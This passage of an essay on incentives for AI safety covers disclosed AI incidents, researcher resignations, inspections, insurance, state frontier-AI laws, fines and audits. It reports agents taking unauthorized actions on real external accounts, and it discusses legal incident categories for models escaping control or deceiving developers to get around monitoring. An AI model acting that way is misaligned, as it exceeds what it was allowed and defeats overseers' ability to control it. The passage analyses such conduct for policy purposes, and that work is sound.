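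Outsiders found other problems. Britain's AI Security Institute saw agents powered by an OpenAI model take two unauthorized actions involving real external accounts and services, according to an August letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), the Texas Democrat who also led the October letter. Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, identified a separate incident.

Anthropic hasn't satisfied its critics either. Rep. Greg Casar had asked both companies for more information about recent security failures, and in September his office said that neither had been as transparent as he had asked.

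Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, because victims and testers revealed many of these incidents. But victims can report only what they notice, and nobody outside a company can see an agent misbehave entirely within the company's systems. The share of published incidents that the company found and disclosed before anyone else did might be a more useful figure than the total.

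### Does leaving in public change anything?

Several researchers have resigned publicly in the hope of changing what their employers do. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that people working on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic left within about a week of each other in February 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic's pretraining team and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that millions of people viewed his posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within the next decade.

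The table compares these departures, and two other public protests, with what the companies did next.

| Public act | What followed | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI departures, spring 2024 | OpenAI stopped threatening to take leavers' shares | A journalist had published the terms |
| Resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic, February 2026 | No clear change; Anthropic dropped its promise to pause that month | – |
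| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Within days, Amodei called for slower AI development | The Hugging Face attack; faster AI research |
| Robinson's essay on leaving OpenAI, October 2026 | OpenAI listed safety improvements | Most seemed to respond to the attack |
| Letter from the three dismissed researchers, October 2026 | OpenAI brought METR and others inside the company | An agreement with the White House |

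The clearest success is the change to OpenAI's exit agreements. The demand was specific, and the company had no good public defence and lost almost nothing by giving way. Even there, the documents probably mattered as much as the departures. It's much harder to find a case in which a resignation made a company delay a model or give a safety team more computing power. When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he complained that his team had been short of computing power, and the company disbanded the team.

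Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a cycle that had already happened at Meta and Google. A company sets up a team to worry about harm, loses interest as commercial pressure grows, and gradually cuts the team's funding. Some team members speak out. The company then dissolves the team in a reorganisation and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility.

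Resignations may do more by influencing people outside the company. After Coxon left, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, and an investor argued that Anthropic ought to mention the danger in its prospectus. Anthropic did so the following month, though its lawyers might have insisted on that anyway.

Warnings made inside a company can have a delayed effect too. The two employees' complaints about monitoring at OpenAI didn't prevent the Hugging Face attack, but they later reached the press and Congress. The 20 Democrats could then point out that OpenAI had left the complaints out of its earlier reply to Casar. They asked the company to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place.

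## Do inspections, liability and insurance make safety profitable?

The House Democrats wanted independent oversight of OpenAI. Older industries have had outside inspectors for decades, and economists have tried to measure the effects of inspections. This is hard because inspectors often go where something has already gone wrong. A factory that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, even without an inspection.

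### Random inspections

California's workplace safety regulator chooses some of the workplaces it inspects at random, which largely avoids this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have inspected but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26% at the inspected workplaces, relative to the others. The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

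The study is less of an experiment than its title suggests. In a review with the same title, the U.S. Department of Labor points out that the researchers didn't have the list from which the regulator drew its random sample, so they had to find comparison firms themselves by matching on characteristics such as industry and region. The department therefore rated the evidence as moderate. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since the data are consistent with a fall in injuries of about 2% to 18%.

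The same researchers later studied a federal programme in which a lottery helped decide which of 13,251 especially dangerous workplaces got an inspection. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports a smaller effect. Inspections reduced serious injuries by about 4% over four years, a result that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) puts the reduction at 9% over five years. The estimates may differ partly because of how the researchers treated workplaces that lost the lottery but got an inspection later anyway.

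Even the lower estimate makes inspections look cheap. Each one cost the government about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries:

$3,400 / 0.8 = $4,250 per injury

On the higher estimate of 2.4 injuries, the cost is about $1,400. Neither figure includes what employers spent on fixing the problems.

Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. If that is right, companies don't always do profitable safety work on their own, since many employers were missing these savings until an inspector arrived. This suggests that an AI developer might also neglect some profitable precautions because its managers are busy with other things.

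### Naming the violators

In 2009, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, began a policy of sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever it proposed a fine above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Plants with fines just above the cutoff are probably not much worse than those just below it, but only the plants above it get the publicity. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this difference to estimate the effect of the publicity.

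After OSHA issued a press release about a plant's safety violations, other plants in the same industry within about three miles had 73% fewer violations. The effect was weaker further away but still visible at 31 miles. Workers also suffered fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement in compliance.

Pressure from customers may explain a little of this. A flavouring manufacturer lost Starbucks as a customer a week after a press release about its safety violations, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy. But Johnson thinks employers were mainly worried about how their own workers would react. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), plants improved only where unions were strong.

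Few AI researchers belong to a union, but a company with a shortage of researchers has to care what they think. A public finding that a developer skipped a required test might therefore hurt the developer more than the fine would. The finding would probably have to come from an official inspector, as OSHA's did.

### A code of conduct without penalties

Companies sometimes offer to police themselves instead. The American chemical industry did so after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made every member join.

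King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe the six codes that the programme's members had to follow. The codes contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Companies had to keep reducing waste, but the codes didn't specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

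King and Lenox followed about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each firm's emissions by how toxic the chemicals were, and compared its plants with others of similar size that made similar products. Members tended to be dirtier than non-members, and in the main analysis they also improved more slowly. The researchers found no sign that membership made firms better, but they are cautious about saying it made them worse, because the difference in improvement disappeared when they looked at changes within each firm.

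The whole industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Without non-members to compare against, the trade association could have presented this drop as proof that its code worked. AI developers have no such comparison group, since all the leading ones already publish safety frameworks.

King and Lenox think the programme worked as a "smoke screen". Once every company had signed the same code, outsiders found it harder to tell the careful ones from the rest. The companies also shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect by improving public relations as well as by reducing pollution.

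A government regulator backed up the nuclear industry's peer reviews. King and Lenox report that the industry's institute has twice shown its assessment of a plant to the regulator, and that one of these cases ended with an order to shut the plant down.

### How an insurer can reward safety

An insurer can make a precaution profitable before anything goes wrong. If it expects to pay out $10 million a year on a developer's policy, it has to charge at least that much. A safeguard that halves the expected claims lets the insurer cut the premium by $5 million, and the developer will buy the safeguard if it costs less than that. The insurer can also inspect the company, require precautions, or refuse to pay if the company broke the policy's terms. Because it sees the claims of many clients, it may learn sooner than any one of them which precautions work.

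Workplace insurance seems to have made safety profitable. American employers pay for insurance that compensates injured workers, and can lower its cost by improving their safety record. The Mercatus Center cites an estimate that this insurance reduces workplace deaths by 22%.

But insurance can also make companies careless, because a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard, and collects cases where they did and cases where they didn't. Some insurers have paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. Others have charged too little to win customers, accepted box-ticking, or encouraged clients to hide information that might be used against them.

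Trout expects insurance to improve safety least for small risks and for accidents that hurt a company's own customers, because market pressure already discourages those. It could help most with catastrophes that hurt third parties. For AI, he proposes a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a single specialised insurer that the main developers own together. A single insurer wouldn't have to undercut rivals, and it would gain from safety research that helped every developer, whereas one developer paying for the same research would be helping its competitors. The law would forbid a developer from setting up an insurer that covered only that developer.

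Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which stands to gain if AI insurance grows, although it didn't fund the article. Under his proposal, developers would own the body meant to discipline them, a weakness Responsible Care shared, though they would all lose money if it was too lenient.

The size of the policy is a bigger problem. If a developer worth $800 billion buys $1 billion of cover and then causes $5 trillion of damage, the insurer loses only $1 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the rest. The policy doesn't help solve the judgment-proof problem, since the developer could have paid the first billion itself. Insurance raises the amount at stake only if it covers more than the company owns, which is feasible for a startup but hardly for Anthropic. For the largest developers, insurance would mainly be useful because an outsider with money at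 risk would have to look closely at their safeguards. Even then, the insurer would have no past AI catastrophes to base its price on.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers have been more willing to cover AI's everyday mistakes than its disasters. Since 2025, businesses have been able to buy policies at the Lloyd's of London insurance market for losses caused by a chatbot that gives customers wrong answers. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company certifies AI agents against its own safety standard and offers insurance for them.

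Insurers have started to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A few months earlier, the Financial Times had reported that insurers including Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities. A company that relies on its general policy may therefore have no cover for a chatbot's mistakes.

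AI developers also struggle to buy enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.006% of the damage in the $5 trillion example.

Cautious insurers could encourage safety by offering cover to developers that pass an inspection, but they have no reason to inspect anyone if they simply exclude AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments rule quickly on the insurers' requests and buy AI only from developers with explicit cover for AI risks.

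### The laws in three states

California, New York and Illinois now regulate the largest AI developers directly. The table shows the main differences.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Reports required |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
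| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

The Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires a developer with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models that only its own staff use. If an incident puts lives in immediate danger, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours.

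The New York law is similar, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but it creates an oversight office that can add reporting requirements. The largest developers will help pay for the office. Illinois adds the audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a "significant new obligation". Lawmakers told Dougherty (2026) that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. Congress could override the state laws, as the Trump administration would like.

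These laws turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but a developer can still weaken the promise. California's law lets a developer rewrite its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause the month after the law took effect. A developer with a vague framework also has less to comply with than one that makes precise commitments.

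California's definition of a critical incident leaves out many near misses. A model that escapes its developer's control counts if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if the deception clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. An attack like the one on Hugging Face, which isn't known to have injured anybody, might not qualify. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill by limiting some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

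California also gives up most of the benefit that OSHA got from its press releases. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and officials will publish only anonymous annual totals. Confidentiality may make developers more willing to report, but researchers deciding where to work won't learn which company had an incident.

### Eight minutes of revenue

With revenue of about $180 million a day, Anthropic takes in enough to pay California's largest fine in about eight minutes:

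$1 million / $180 million × 1,440 minutes = 8 minutes

The $3 million fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois equals 24 minutes of revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York had originally set its fines at $10 million and $30 million. The larger fine equals only four hours of revenue.

Suppose that Anthropic could launch a model a week early by skipping a test its framework required, and that this raised its sales that week by 1%. It would gain:

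7 × $180 million × 1% = $12.6 million

A $1 million fine would take back less than a twelfth of that, and only if the state found out. Even for a company that barely meets the $500 million threshold, the fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue.

The fines could add up over several violations, and a public case by an attorney general could drive away a developer's customers and recruits. As with OSHA's fines, the publicity may matter more than the money. Still, a fine set as a share of revenue would keep its deterrent effect as the companies grew.

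A rule with a serious penalty could do more. Tsoy's model of travel agencies and their AI supplier covers only everyday errors. In the model, requiring a minimum level of safety makes companies invest more in safety. Very strict rules also reduce their profits, which might slow the adoption of AI or drive the supplier out of the market.

### Lawsuits over deaths

Lawsuits have already changed some products. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide brought a similar case against OpenAI, which denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

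About a month after the second lawsuit, OpenAI launched parental controls, which let parents limit how a teenager uses ChatGPT and can alert them to signs of serious distress. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families.

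Regulators and legislators were pressing the companies at the same time, so the lawsuits don't fully explain the companies' changes. But Character.AI gave up a whole group of users, a bigger sacrifice than most voluntary safety promises have required of a developer. A company that changes nothing can also expect more such lawsuits, because millions of teenagers use chatbots.

These families knew which product their teenager had used, and the conversations were on record. The victims of a larger disaster might not have such evidence. If someone used an AI model to help make a biological weapon, investigators might never learn which model it was.

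### Who pays the auditor?

An audit can look for problems before anyone is hurt. Brundage and colleagues want outside experts to check developers' safety claims using confidential information, such as records of how a company makes safety decisions and interviews with its staff. The experts would also check models used inside the company. Several co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI, so they may benefit if such audits become common.

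The paper sets out four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out the possibility that the company was deceiving them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues say that nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level. They also warn that an audit can go out of date within days because developers change their models so often.

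The chemical industry's experience with outside certification is discouraging. Its Responsible Care program made certification compulsory for members from 2005. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) found no detectable effect on emissions. Accidents are rare enough that the first study could have missed a modest benefit, but emissions are easier to measure.

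An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests one way in which audits can fail. The state required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. An auditor who reported bad news risked losing the client, and some audits cost less than it would have cost to take the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly gave half of 473 plants a different system:

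1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the work.
3. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. The new system cut these false readings by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest people. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest reduced it most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

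The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Gujarat's audits were also easier to check than audits of AI models, because a second engineer could measure the same chimney. Two experts who examine the same AI model may disagree in good faith about whether its safeguards are good enough.

Under the Illinois law, each developer will hire its own auditor, which repeats at least part of the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. There are few qualified firms and only a handful of clients, so losing one could hurt an auditor badly. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the audit covers compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks. An auditor could therefore confirm that a developer had fully followed its framework even if the framework was weak.

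Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking a job with a company they have audited. They also call for other ways of paying auditors and for a public body to check the auditors' work. New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of oversight. A state could fund audits the same way and choose the auditors itself.

### Which incentives reach rare disasters

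Lawsuits and insurance priced on past claims work best when harm is frequent and people can trace it to a company. They give developers good reason to protect teenagers who use chatbots and businesses that rely on chatbots' answers. Workplace inspections also reduce common injuries, but nobody has shown that they prevent explosions.

To help prevent rare disasters, an incentive has to reward companies for taking precautions, or punish them for failing to, before anyone knows whether the precautions were needed. Independent audits and insurance conditions could do this, but only if companies that fall short face a serious consequence, such as losing the right to release a model. California's law does not let officials take away that right. If an auditor in Illinois finds in 2028 that a developer has ignored its own framework, the state can seek a first fine of up to $1 million.
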